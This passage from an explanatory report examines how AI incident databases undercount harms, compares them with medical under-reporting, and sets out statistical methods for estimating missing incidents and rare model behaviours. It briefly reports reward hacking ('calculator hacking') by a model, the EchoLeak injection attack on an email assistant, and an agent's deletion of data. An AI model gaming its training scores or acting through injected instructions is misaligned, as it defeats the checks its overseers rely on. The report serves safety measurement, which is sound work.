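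Harm to workers can be hard to find even after an incident has passed all six filters. In *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, Ledford (2025) searched the 721 incidents in the AIID in August 2024. The AIID had no direct filter for workers, so Ledford tried words such as "hiring", "firing" and "workplace", read the results and judged that 57 incidents were about harm to labour. A search for "scheduling" returned six incidents, all relevant, and a search for "compensation" returned 33, of which 11 were relevant. Either search alone would have missed most of the 57.

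The OECD monitor does have a label for workers, and it returned 600 American incidents from January 2023 to August 2024. But the label also covers people who build AI systems, and Ledford found that the incidents clustered in arts and entertainment, where the Hollywood strikes had drawn heavy coverage. Construction and hospitality had few or none. AI may harm few construction workers and hotel staff, or few journalists may write about them. Ledford's searches show that the databases are a poor guide to harm at work, but we can't tell from the searches how many cases are missing.

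Fraud is better recorded, because some victims complain to the authorities. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AIID and found 21 entries for 2025 about investment scams that targeted Americans with deepfakes. In the same year the FBI received about 73,000 complaints of investment fraud, of which about 4,400 mentioned AI. These numbers are more comparable than those for chatbots, but a single AIID entry may cover one victim or a huge campaign. The total for all 21 entries could be anywhere from 23 to 970,166 victims.

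Most victims do not complain to an official body. Mengesha and colleagues cite research in which about 4.8 per cent of victims of mass-market fraud had complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, an American consumer organisation. If the same rate applied here, 4,400 complaints would imply about 92,000 victims. The figure is useful because it measures how often cases pass through something close to the disclosure filter. However, the surveys behind it date from 2005 to 2017, and people who lose their savings may be more likely to complain than people who lose fifty dollars. Some victims who did complain may not have realised that the video was a deepfake.

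Evidence from the financial industry is even thinner. The same researchers looked for AI-enabled cyberattacks that led to data breaches at large financial organisations, and found one AIID entry for the year to October 2024 and two for the following year. The telecommunications company Verizon, which collects breach data from investigators and insurers, recorded 117 breaches at such organisations in the first year and 50 in the second, but doesn't say which of the attackers used AI. Mengesha and colleagues assume that nearly all sophisticated attackers now do. If so, the AIID has missed almost all of these AI-enabled breaches, but no public data can confirm this.

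Verizon's data also suggest that near misses go unrecorded. About 87 per cent of the security incidents Verizon recorded at these large organisations in the first year were actual breaches, and about 96 per cent in the second. Attackers are very unlikely to succeed that often. The firms probably deal with failed attacks themselves, so outsiders hear mainly about the breaches that firms must disclose by law.

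The researchers decline to estimate a total for some harms, including wrongful arrests that followed mistakes by facial recognition software. They cite the American Civil Liberties Union, which had documented ten such arrests through 2024, but lists like this include only cases that reached a court or the press. The true number depends partly on how often police search for faces. State and local forces make most of these searches, and nobody keeps a full count of theirs. Seven federal agencies alone had made about 60,000 searches by April 2023.

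The databases draw heavily on English-language news, so they should miss more incidents outside the English-speaking world, but there is very little data and how many more they miss is unknown. Some are still recorded. For example, *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) reports that changes to Google's search algorithms in November 2024 cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80 per cent. The victims were journalists, who are better placed than most people to publicise what happened to them.

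### What companies tell investors

The Turkish case comes from a larger study of whether companies disclose the kinds of harm that the databases record. Allmendinger and colleagues merged the AIID, AIAAIC and the OECD monitor into 9,001 separate incidents up to September 2026. They then examined companies' filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator. These companies must describe any risk a reasonable investor would consider important, and they may be liable if they mislead.

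For 1,901 of the incidents, a company involved had made filings both before and after. The researchers used language models to sort the incidents and the filings' passages about AI into 24 types of risk. They counted an incident as missed if the company had not mentioned that type of risk before the incident or in its next regular filing, and had not reported the incident itself.

This test is lenient, because one general sentence about AI making errors can be enough to pass, yet companies failed it for half of the incidents. They disclosed the type of risk for 67 per cent of system failures, such as false output or security holes, but for only 2 per cent of harms to society, such as disinformation or the concentration of power. In the same month as the Turkish case, Google's chatbot Gemini told a student to die. Google's parent company, Alphabet, warned investors about that type of risk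 in filings before and after the incident, but did not mention the type of harm that the Turkish outlets suffered in either.

The legal standard probably explains much of this. A student who has been threatened can sue, which is a risk to investors, but damage to a country's press rarely costs the company anything. A company can also be so large that no single incident matters to its investors. Amazon had disclosed the relevant type of risk beforehand for only 8 of its 150 incidents. Allmendinger and colleagues stress that a missed incident is not evidence that the company broke the law.

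Companies have begun to disclose more. The share of incidents missed fell from 68 per cent in 2022 to 26 per cent in the first half of 2026. For harms to society, however, it fell only from 99 per cent before 2024 to 96 per cent since.

Because the study starts from recorded incidents, it cannot count unrecorded ones. But it shows how much the public record depends on people outside the companies. The companies themselves reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents, or less than 2 per cent. They may well report an even smaller share of the failures that no journalist has found, since there is no public story to respond to. Most AI incidents (6,771 of the 9,001) fall outside this system altogether because they involved no company that files with the SEC. OpenAI, which does not file with the SEC, had more incidents than any company that does except Alphabet.

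### Hospitals and drug reactions

Medicine is one of the few fields where people have measured how much a reporting system misses. Reviewers from the Office of Inspector General, the internal oversight office of the US Department of Health and Human Services, searched medical records for patients harmed by hospital care, then checked whether the hospitals had noticed. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events*, they found 299 harmful events among 770 patients discharged in October 2018. The patients were all on Medicare, the federal insurance scheme mainly for older people.

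HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, published in July 2025, found that hospitals missed 49 per cent of these events, even though they have trained staff and a chart for every patient. A 2012 report had put the share at 86 per cent. In 46 per cent of the missed events, staff had not thought of what happened as harm, according to Open Minds' *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half Of Patient Harm Events Among Medicare Beneficiaries*. In other cases, they were not required to report it.

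That figure covers only whether the hospital's own system captured the event. A companion HHS OIG report, *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, found that hospitals passed few of the captured events on to federal or state authorities. Coverage at the national level, which is the closer comparison for a public AI database, was therefore much lower than half.

For medicines, the usual reference is a 2006 review by Hazell and Shakir. It covers studies that compared the drug reactions doctors chose to report with those found by closer monitoring in hospitals and general practices. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* says the review found under-reporting as high as 94 per cent.

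Doctors often don't report even the worst reactions. The same article describes a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening condition in which the skin peels away. The researchers found 674 episodes over six years, and doctors had reported only 4 per cent of them to the national programme.

Neither the 49 nor the 94 per cent can be applied to AI. The hospital rate would imply that the AIID's 1,460 incidents come from a total of about 2,900, and the drug rate would imply about 24,000, with no good reason to prefer either. Rates vary too much even within medicine. Staff at one Australian hospital had filed reports for about 72 per cent of patients with severe skin reactions to drugs, compared with the 4 per cent in Canada for the same general kind of reaction. The share that hospitals missed also fell by more than a third between the two American reports.

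The conditions for reporting also differ. A nurse sees the patient, knows which drugs the patient took and has a form to fill in. A rejected job applicant may not know that software was involved. AI databases therefore probably miss a larger share of harms like the applicant's than hospitals miss of harms to patients. They probably miss a smaller share of fatal driverless-car crashes.

Both medical rates exist because researchers could compare the reports with a fuller count. The inspector general's reviewers had patients' charts. *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs* (Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues, 2022) compared voluntary reports about two eye medicines with a study that actively looked for reactions, and expressed both per 10,000 daily doses. AI has no standard unit like a daily dose, and few outsiders can see enough of a system's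 use to look for harm in it. A developer could come closest to such a comparison by having experts read a random sample of its logs and checking how many of the harms they found were already in its own incident files.

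## Can statistics correct for the missing cases?

Most people who study AI harm have only the recorded incidents, because few outsiders will ever see a random sample of a developer's logs. From these they want to estimate which systems are most dangerous and how many incidents are missing from the records. Statisticians have methods for both, several borrowed from ecology. Each method replaces the missing data with an assumption, and some of the usual assumptions are plainly false for AI incidents.

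### The missing comparison group

Suppose a database holds 100 incidents, and in 80 of them no person reviewed what the AI system did before it took effect. This looks like strong evidence for human review, but the number means little until we know how much people use systems with and without review. We need the risk ratio, which is the rate of harm without review divided by the rate with it:

$$RR=\frac{80/E_{\text{no review}}}{20/E_{\text{review}}}$$

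Here *E* is the exposure of each kind of system. If systems without review account for 80 per cent of use, the ratio is (80/80)/(20/20) = 1, and review makes no difference. If they account for half, the ratio is (80/50)/(20/50) = 4.

Unequal reporting changes the answer again. Journalists might take more interest in an incident when nobody was reviewing the system. If this makes incidents without review twice as likely to reach the database, we have to halve the 80 before comparing it with the 20, and the ratio falls from 4 to 2.

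| Share of use without review | Risk ratio if reporting is equal | Risk ratio if incidents without review are twice as likely to be reported |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 4 | 2 |

So systems without review could be four times as dangerous as systems with review, or half as dangerous, and the same 100 records would fit either case.

Exposure data is hard to find for most kinds of AI. *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) treats driverless cars as the exception, because regulators can count miles. Nearly all of the 500 largest American companies use software to track job applicants, but nobody counts the individual hiring decisions that AI influences.

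In medicine, the rate of harm depends on the unit chosen for counting AI use. Santoro lists several: every output of a model, every decision in which a clinician responds to a recommendation, and every patient encounter in which an AI system is active. Suppose one tool produces 200 background outputs during a hospital stay, another makes five recommendations, and each tool harms one patient in 1,000. The tools are equally dangerous per patient, but the first looks 40 times safer per output. Santoro thinks better logging could make it possible to count clinicians' decisions, though a rate per decision still wouldn't show that the AI caused the harm.

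### The Agent Incident Registry

The Agent Incident Registry (AIR) has this problem in real data. To build it, Kumar, HN and colleagues (*The Agent Incident Registry*, 2026) searched 17 kinds of source, including existing incident databases, security advisories, researchers' reports, court records and the press, and found 602 candidates. They linked candidates that shared an identifier or quotation or had similar titles, and a curator checked every link. Merging 115 duplicates left 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and early September 2026.

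Each record must include a word-for-word quotation from a source that the compilers could retrieve. Another 52 leads didn't meet this requirement, so the statistics exclude them. A second person reviewed every label but could see the first person's choices, so the review doesn't show how often two people would agree if they labeled independently. The compilers disclose that their employer sells security products for AI agents.

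AIR separates realised harm, where a real party suffered a consequence, from demonstrated capability, where somebody showed that harm was possible. It classes the Replit deletion as realised harm and EchoLeak, the email attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, as demonstrated capability, because nobody documented harm to a customer from EchoLeak.

The main analysis covers the 336 records in which a generative AI agent itself acted, and 81 of these (24 per cent) involve realised harm. The share is 8 per cent for both assistants and agents that need a person's approval, 24 per cent for semi-autonomous agents and 54 per cent for fully autonomous ones. These figures alone do not prove that autonomy makes agents dangerous.

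The pattern comes almost entirely from how the events became public. Some records describe field events, meaning attacks in the wild and failures without an attacker. Each of the others describes either a responsibly disclosed vulnerability or a demonstration by researchers. The table regroups the counts that Kumar and colleagues publish.

| Autonomy | Records | Realised harm | Field events as a share of records | Realised harm among field events | Realised harm among disclosures and demonstrations |
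|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 83 | 8% | 8% | 6 of 7 | 1 of 76 |
| Needs approval | 25 | 8% | 8% | 2 of 2 | 0 of 23 |
| Semi-autonomous | 169 | 24% | 31% | 40 of 52 | 0 of 117 |
| Fully autonomous | 59 | 54% | 56% | 30 of 33 | 2 of 26 |

At every level of autonomy, most field events involve realised harm and very few disclosures and demonstrations do. The overall share of records with realised harm differs between levels because most records about assistants came from researchers looking for weaknesses, while most records about fully autonomous agents came from something going wrong in use. When Kumar and colleagues gave every level the same mix of disclosure types, using the full set of 487 records, the shares became 42, 41, 34 and 45 per cent. They don't rely much on these figures either, because there are only three field events among the agents that need approval.

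AIR has no records of agents that did their work without trouble, so even a difference that survived this adjustment would not be a difference in risk. If researchers published 100 harmless demonstrations on fully autonomous agents, the share of realised harm at that level of autonomy would drop from 54 to 20 per cent without any agent becoming safer.

A few prolific publishers also have a large effect on the totals. Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* (2026) warns on its web page that counts "track who publishes, not who gets attacked". One independent research site supplied 75 of the 336 records, none of which involved realised harm. Without that site, the share of records involving realised harm rises from 24 to 31 per cent, and without the ten largest sources it rises to 40 per cent. An ordinary 95 per cent confidence interval for the share runs from 20 to 29 per cent, but it treats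 every record as independent evidence. When Kumar and colleagues resampled whole sources instead of single records, the interval widened to between 15 and 38 per cent.

### Setting limits on the error

When nobody knows how to fill in missing information, researchers can try both extremes and report the range. Kumar and colleagues did this for 113 records in which it was debatable whether the agent had acted or had some other role. Across all the records in which they judged that the agent had acted, including those about physical machines, 33 per cent involved realised harm. Deciding every debatable case to minimise that share gives 27 per cent, and deciding every one to maximise it gives 42 per cent.

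The economist Charles Manski developed bounds of this kind for data with selection problems, and Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, propose using them on incident databases. They are easy to work out for the example of human review. Let *s* be the share of recorded incidents without review, here 0.8, and let ρ be the fraction of all incidents that went unreported. At one extreme, every unreported incident had human review, and at the other, none did. The true share therefore satisfies

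$$(1-\rho)\,s \;\le\; \text{true share} \;\le\; (1-\rho)\,s+\rho$$

The last column of the table turns this into a risk ratio, assuming that people use the two kinds of system equally.

| Unreported incidents | True share without review | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 4 |
| 20% | 64% to 84% | 1.8 to 5.3 |
| 50% | 40% to 90% | 0.7 to 9 |
| 90% | 8% to 98% | 0.09 to 49 |

If more than 37.5 per cent of incidents go unreported, the range includes 1, and we cannot tell from the records alone which kind of system is more dangerous. Even American hospitals missed about half of the harm to their patients, so the bounds are valid but of little use for most AI harms.

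An assumption about reporting rates narrows the range of possible ratios. If the rates for the two kinds of incident differ by no more than a factor of two, a recorded ratio of 4 means the true ratio is between 2 and 8. If they differ by up to a factor of four, it is between 1 and 16. The two sides of an argument can then at least identify what they disagree about. Anyone who claims that missing review is dangerous has to argue that incidents without it are less than four times as likely to be reported as incidents with it.

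The ratio could also mislead because the systems differ in some other way. Companies that skip review might also use older models, for example. The E-value, which Srivastava and Sah also recommend, measures how strong such a hidden difference would have to be:

$$RR+\sqrt{RR(RR-1)}=4+\sqrt{12}\approx 7.5$$

Old models could account for the whole ratio only if they were linked to both the lack of review and harm by a factor of at least 7.5. This calculation doesn't cover unequal reporting, and a fourfold difference in reporting would be enough to account for the ratio.

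Srivastava and Sah want to test whether more automation leads to more harm. They say a credible study would need more than 500 incidents, at least 75 of them from systems with little automation, as well as expert coding and a count of the deployments behind the incidents. AIR is nearly big enough, but it has no count of deployments.

### Estimating how many events are missing

Bounds require a value for ρ, and capture-recapture is the best-known way to estimate it. Ecologists use this method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them, put them back, and count how many marked fish are in a second catch.

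Two incident databases can take the place of the two catches. Suppose database A lists 400 incidents from one year, database B lists 300, and 120 are on both lists. B then has 120 of A's 400 incidents, or 30 per cent. If B is just as likely to have an incident that A lacks, B's 300 incidents are also 30 per cent of the total:

$$\hat N=\frac{n_A\,n_B}{m}=\frac{400\times 300}{120}=1{,}000$$

The databases together hold 400 + 300 − 120 = 580 separate incidents, so about 420 of the estimated 1,000 are missing from both. The margin of error from chance is roughly 115 either way on the total, but a false assumption can throw the estimate off by much more.

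The formula depends on B being no more likely to include an incident that A has than one that A lacks. Databases that draw on the same news break this assumption. Suppose 1,000 incidents occurred and A has 400 of them. B has 60 per cent of the incidents in A, because both follow the same newspapers, but only 10 per cent of the rest. B's total is still 300, but 240 of those are also in A, and the formula gives 400 × 300/240 = 500. The two databases together hold 460 incidents, so an analyst would conclude that 40 were missing when the real number was 540.

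Mengesha and colleagues judge that the AIID and the OECD monitor probably share a substantial part of their sources. Allmendinger and colleagues say that incident databases over-represent large, English-speaking AI companies. Both databases are therefore likely to include an incident at a famous American company and to miss one at a small Indonesian lender.

The estimate can be too low even if the databases never copy the same article. Imagine that 500 of the 1,000 incidents are car crashes, and that each database independently picks up 60 per cent of them. The other 500 are cases where software wrongly rejected a job applicant, and no journalist hears of them. Each database then lists 300 incidents, 180 are on both lists, and the estimate is exactly 500, which includes all the crashes but none of the rejected applicants.

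Other errors push the estimate up. An analyst can miss that two entries describe the same event because the databases count incidents differently. If the analyst spots only 60 of the 120 shared incidents, the estimate doubles to 2,000. The overlap can also be too small because the databases specialise in different countries or kinds of harm. For the AIID and the OECD monitor, reliance on the same news coverage is probably the bigger problem, so an estimate based on carefully matched entries would be best read as a minimum.

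With three or more lists, statisticians can model some of the dependence between them. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) uses data, grouped by period or region, on which of several reporting systems recorded each fatal incident. Incidents that no system reported are missing from the data, so statisticians still have to use the model to estimate their number.

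The choice of model can change the estimate considerably. *Estimating Prevalence of Post-war Health Disorders Using Capture-recapture Data* (2022) compares six methods on lists of military personnel who developed ALS, a fatal nerve disease, around the time of the 1991 Gulf War. For personnel deployed to the war, the estimates range from 40 cases, which would mean the lists missed nobody, to 53. The paper uses the highest estimate. With it, the yearly rate rises from 0.57 to 0.76 per 100,000 among deployed personnel, but only from 0.38 to 0.44 among the others. The risk ratio rises from 1.5 to about 1.7, so unequal reporting had hidden part of the difference between the two groups.

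Kumar and colleagues had 115 duplicates but declined to try something similar, because their 17 kinds of source overlap and nobody sampled them at random. They therefore can't use the duplicates to estimate how many events were never disclosed.

Researchers can test an estimate of missing cases by hiding known cases on purpose. *Recovering Hidden Wildlife–Vehicle Collisions from Existing Crash Data* (2026) proposes this because no real crash file contains the true total. The test relabels up to 75 per cent of confirmed collisions with animals as ordinary crashes, then compares the estimated shortfall with the known one. Researchers could delete entries from an AI database in the same way. However, the deleted entries would all be incidents that somebody had reported, so a method could pass the test and still fail on incidents that nobody reports.

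### Kinds of failure not yet seen

Capture-recapture estimates how many incidents are missing, but people who write safety standards also need to know about missing failure modes. I. J. Good published the classic method for this in 1953, and *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) traces it to his wartime code-breaking work with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park. The method estimates the *missing mass*, the probability that the next observation will be of a kind not seen before.

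The estimate is the fraction of records whose kind would no longer appear in the collection if that one record were removed. This happens only when the record is the sole example of its kind. If *f*₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once and *n* is the number of records, the estimate is therefore *f*₁/*n*.

Suppose 500 incident records fall into 60 failure modes, with 20 modes seen once and 10 seen twice. The estimated missing mass is 20/500, or 4 per cent, so about one new record in 25 should show a new failure mode. With so few records, the estimate could be far off. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a mathematical bound on the error, which is about 23 percentage points for 500 independent records at 95 per cent confidence. The actual error will usually be much smaller, but nobody can guarantee that in advance.

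The Chao1 formula estimates how many kinds are missing. Assume that every rare kind turns up λ times on average in a collection of this size. Under the standard model of random counts, the proportions of these kinds seen zero times, once and twice are

$$e^{-\lambda},\qquad \lambda e^{-\lambda},\qquad \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda^2e^{-\lambda}$$

Squaring the second and dividing by twice the third gives the first. We can therefore estimate the number of unseen kinds, *f*₀, from the number seen once and the number seen twice:

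$$\hat f_0=\frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}=\frac{20^2}{2\times 10}=20$$

The estimated total is 80 failure modes, including 20 that nobody has recorded. Some rare kinds are much rarer than others, which tends to make the formula's estimate too low, so ecologists treat it as a minimum.

Both estimates depend heavily on how an editor sorts the records. An editor who preferred broader categories might merge ten of the modes seen once into common ones. That would leave 50 modes, ten of them seen once, and Chao1 would give an estimate of five unseen modes instead of 20 from the same incidents. An editor who put every incident in its own category would get a missing mass of 100 per cent.

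*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) encounters this problem when it applies the same statistic to text from language models. Sorting by wording counts paraphrases as different kinds, which inflates the number of kinds seen once. The samples also arrived in groups, which violates the assumption that their order carries no information. News stories come in groups too, because reporters look for similar cases after a shocking one.

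Missing mass also weights failure modes by frequency, not severity. An unrecorded failure mode that accounts for one incident in a million adds one millionth to the missing mass, even if it would kill a thousand people.

A more basic limit is that these estimates describe only future records from the same source. If newspapers never report a certain kind of failure, it adds nothing to the missing mass or to Chao1. The estimates also assume that the conditions that produce incidents stay the same. Records about chatbots that could only write text would not have helped anyone estimate how many new kinds of failure would appear once companies gave the same models access to email and databases.

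### What happened when software testers tried it

Software testers have used these estimators for years, under conditions that suit the estimators far better than news reports do. In fuzzing, a program feeds software enormous numbers of altered inputs to see whether it crashes. *STADS* (2018), short for "Software Testing as Species Discovery", treats each distinct path through the code as a species and each input as an animal that an ecologist has caught.

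Its main example is a widely used library for opening images. After 12 hours the fuzzer had tried 63.6 million inputs and found 4,944 paths, of which 447 had come up once and 70 twice. The missing mass was 447/63,600,000, or about 7 in a million. After 24 hours it had fallen to about 8 in ten million. The estimate was useful even though the fuzzer had found no crashes. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that an input that exposes the first error would also be a new kind of input, so the missing mass is an upper limit on the chance that the next input exposes one.

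Chao1 was less accurate early on. At 12 hours it implied a total of about 6,370 paths, nearly a fifth too high. At 24 hours it implied about 5,200, fewer than the 5,392 the fuzzer had found by the end of a week. By then the estimate had settled at 5,408.

Part of the difficulty is that when a fuzzer finds something new, it makes more inputs like it, so the inputs are neither independent nor drawn from a fixed source. Ten minutes into one run, *STADS* forecast that code coverage would rise from 70.5 to 71.7 per cent in the next five minutes, but it rose to 83.3 per cent. The paper also states that its claims hold only for inputs the fuzzer can generate.

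Later work has been cautious. Böhme and colleagues found that existing methods significantly underestimate the risk of undiscovered bugs in the most common type of fuzzing, according to *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025). In *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025), Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues plan to test 12 estimators of this family on artificial programs for which they know the right answer. They also plan to use 32 real programs, for which they don't know the right answer. For these, they would group the inputs into longer or shorter blocks of time and check whether the estimates agree, as they should if the method is reliable.

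People who work with incident databases could easily run that check too. If counting failure modes by month and counting them by quarter gave very different totals, nobody should trust either one. Agreement would be weaker evidence that the totals are right, because both counts rely on the same news sources and would miss the same incidents.

### When nothing has gone wrong

A tester who sees no failures at all can still set a limit on the failure rate. If each trial fails with probability *p*, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper limit is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 per cent:

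$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

This is the *rule of three*, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. A developer who finds no harmful replies in 1,000 test conversations can rule out a rate above about 0.3 per cent. If the product then handles 10 million conversations, up to about 30,000 could still be harmful.

The rule shows that a clean record proves little about rare disasters. Ten years without an accident rule out only a yearly chance above 26 per cent (calculated with the exact formula, which is more accurate than 3/*n* for such a small number). To show that driverless cars kill fewer than one person per 100 million miles, a company would need 300 million miles without a death. Mengesha and colleagues' estimates for 2024 and 2025 add up to 244 million miles.

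The trials also have to be independent and resemble later use, and the tester has to notice every failure. If the tester notices only half of the failures, the limit doubles.

Finding nothing in an incident database is much weaker evidence than finding nothing in a test, because most failures would never have reached the database. Suppose each biased credit decision had a 1-in-2,000 chance of being recorded, the illustrative rate for that kind of harm in the table of six filters. Zero entries would then be compatible with as many as 6,000 biased decisions. Even that limit holds only if cases are recorded independently of one another, which is unlikely.

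### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

Developers can choose how many times to test a model, so they can apply these ideas to much better data than incident records. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that OpenAI says it has begun to use in its safety reviews (*Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment*, 2026). The researchers take real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, remove identifying details, and have the new model write the next reply. Another model then checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour.

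In a study of about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. When a rate changed by at least half between models, the forecast got the direction right 84 per cent of the time. But for GPT-5.4 the method was no more accurate overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue, because many of those rates hardly changed.

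The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking. In reward hacking, a model exploits flaws in the way its training scores it. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues trace most of the error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. If the two had matched perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

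They set the threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour at about 0.003 per cent. In a service with a billion conversations, a behaviour just below that threshold would occur nearly 30,000 times. Developers need more than direct counting to forecast anything much rarer.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information out of each test question by estimating the probability *p* of a bad answer, since a model may refuse a dangerous request 999 times and comply once. They find that, for the highest *p* among the questions asked, −log(−log *p*) tends to rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of questions. They fit the line to the ten riskiest questions and extend it to larger numbers of questions.

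For example, suppose the riskiest of 100 questions has a 0.1 per cent chance of producing a bad answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1 per cent chance. Extending the straight line gives about 4.6 per cent for the riskiest of 10,000 and 13 per cent for the riskiest of 100,000.

When Jones and colleagues used 900 questions to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86 per cent of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the actual figure. In a wider set of tests on the riskiest question, 72 per cent of forecasts were that close. The method underestimated the risk 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method based on the whole distribution. A factor of ten is a wide margin, but a developer may still be able to judge from such a forecast whether to expect a failure in the first week of use or hardly ever.

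Researchers can also make rare failures happen more often and then correct for it. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a way to alter a model so that it gives harmful answers more readily. If the altered model produces an answer 1,000 times as often as the original, each occurrence is given a weight of one-thousandth. The paper reports estimating probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. The same number of samples from the original model would contain 0.05 harmful answers on average.

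In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of rare behaviour in stages. For example, to estimate how often a model produces an extremely long answer, they could keep the prompts that gave the longest 10 per cent of answers, generate variations on them, and again keep the longest 10 per cent. After three rounds, the remaining answers would represent behaviour with a probability of 0.1³, or 1 in 1,000. They tested 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with as few as 200 evaluations. But they generated the prompts from random numbers, and the results varied substantially with how they did this, so they warn against reading the probabilities as rates in actual use.

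The other forecasts also depend on where the prompts come from. Jones and colleagues assume that people will keep asking the same kinds of question, but more often. They did not study how results change when attackers adapt to a model or users find new purposes for it. Williams and colleagues use real conversations, but they exclude those from business customers, programmers who connect to the model directly and OpenAI's coding product, as well as any chat with an attached file. Their conversations also began with an older model, so they may contain few of the tasks that people would attempt only with a more capable one.

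## Do rules drawn from past accidents prevent new kinds of accident?

A rule written from past accidents works best when the next accident resembles an earlier one, as many accidents do. McGregor started the AIID because companies were repeating one another's mistakes, and he took aviation as his model. Commercial aeroplanes had 51 fatal accidents in 1929, roughly one for every million miles flown, according to Downer (2017), in *Book Review*. Most people would agree that accident investigation has been worthwhile since then. But AI may not meet the conditions that made aviation's lessons last, and even in aviation a new design can fail in a new way.

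### A failure known since 2023

In June 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief in *Mata v. Avianca*, an injury claim against an airline. ChatGPT had invented at least six of the court decisions cited in the brief. When the judge questioned the citations, the lawyers stood by them and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. The programmer Simon Willison expected the publicity to "inoculate" lawyers against the mistake, but in *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025) he called that expectation naive.

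He was commenting on a database that Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, started in April 2025. The database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, generally includes a case only if a court found or implied that somebody relied on invented material, so an accusation by the other side isn't enough. It held 129 cases in spring 2025, according to The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content* (2025), and 2,334 by late November 2026, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

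That total can only go up, but the number of new cases has been falling. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the first seven or eight weeks of the fourth. Meanwhile, the share of law firms' summer associates using AI at work rose from 80 to 96 per cent in a year, according to a survey cited in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026). If AI use also rose among other people who file court documents, the rate of invented citations per use fell faster than the number of new cases.

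The count is certainly too low. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026) points out that many of the inventions go unnoticed, that judges don't mention every one they spot, and that most rulings come from state trial courts, where researchers cannot easily find them. These gaps could explain the fall only if they widened during 2026, which might have happened if judges grew tired of writing about the problem. Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools for the fall, and he doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered.

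The cases kept coming for more than two years after the failure, its cause and an easy remedy became public. One reason is that most of the people who make the mistake are not lawyers and have probably never heard of *Mata*. An analysis by the company LawDistrict, reported in Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026), found that 60 per cent of the American cases involved people representing themselves.

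Knowing that chatbots invent quotations didn't always stop lawyers from filing them. In a Louisiana case described in The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), a clerk found invented quotations in a lawyer's first draft. The lawyer asked the chatbot Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven more false or misrepresented quotations, fined him $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course.

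Courts did enforce the duty to check, but unevenly and only after errors had been made. Monetary sanctions total more than $1.15 million, yet one court may issue a warning for an error that leads to a suspension in another. At least one American state has amended its court rules so that filings must include verification that the authorities they cite exist, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). The amendment came about three years after *Mata*, and it still relies on the person filing to do the checking.

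A court could use software to look up every citation on the day of filing, which would catch most of the wholly invented ones. Invented citations make up 53 per cent of the errors that LawDistrict counted. Another 26 per cent misdescribe a real case, and somebody would probably have to read the case to notice.

Scientists also applied the lesson from law poorly. A team led by Maxim Topaz at Columbia University checked 21.6 million references in 500,000 scientific papers, according to the Polish technology site Spider's Web (*Cytują badania, których nie ma. Skala problemu poraża*, 2026). The share of papers with at least one suspect reference rose from 6.3 in every 10,000 in 2023 to 23 in the first quarter of 2026. Two experts examined 400 of the suspect references and confirmed that 86 per cent were fictitious. The timing makes it likely that AI invented them, but the study doesn't prove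 it.

Lawyers gain from exposing fake cases cited by the other side, but scientists usually have no opponent checking their papers, which may be why fake references can survive peer review. The study ends in March 2026, though, just before the legal count began to fall, so the trend in papers may have turned since.

### Why the method works for jetliners

*The Aviation Paradox*, by the sociologist John Downer (2017), examines how anyone can know that a new airliner is safe. American regulators require each safety-critical system to run for more than a billion flight hours, on average, before it fails. Testing one system for that long would take over 114,000 years, so engineers test the parts and multiply their probabilities of failure. If two independent parts each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing, the chance that both fail is 1 in 100 million.

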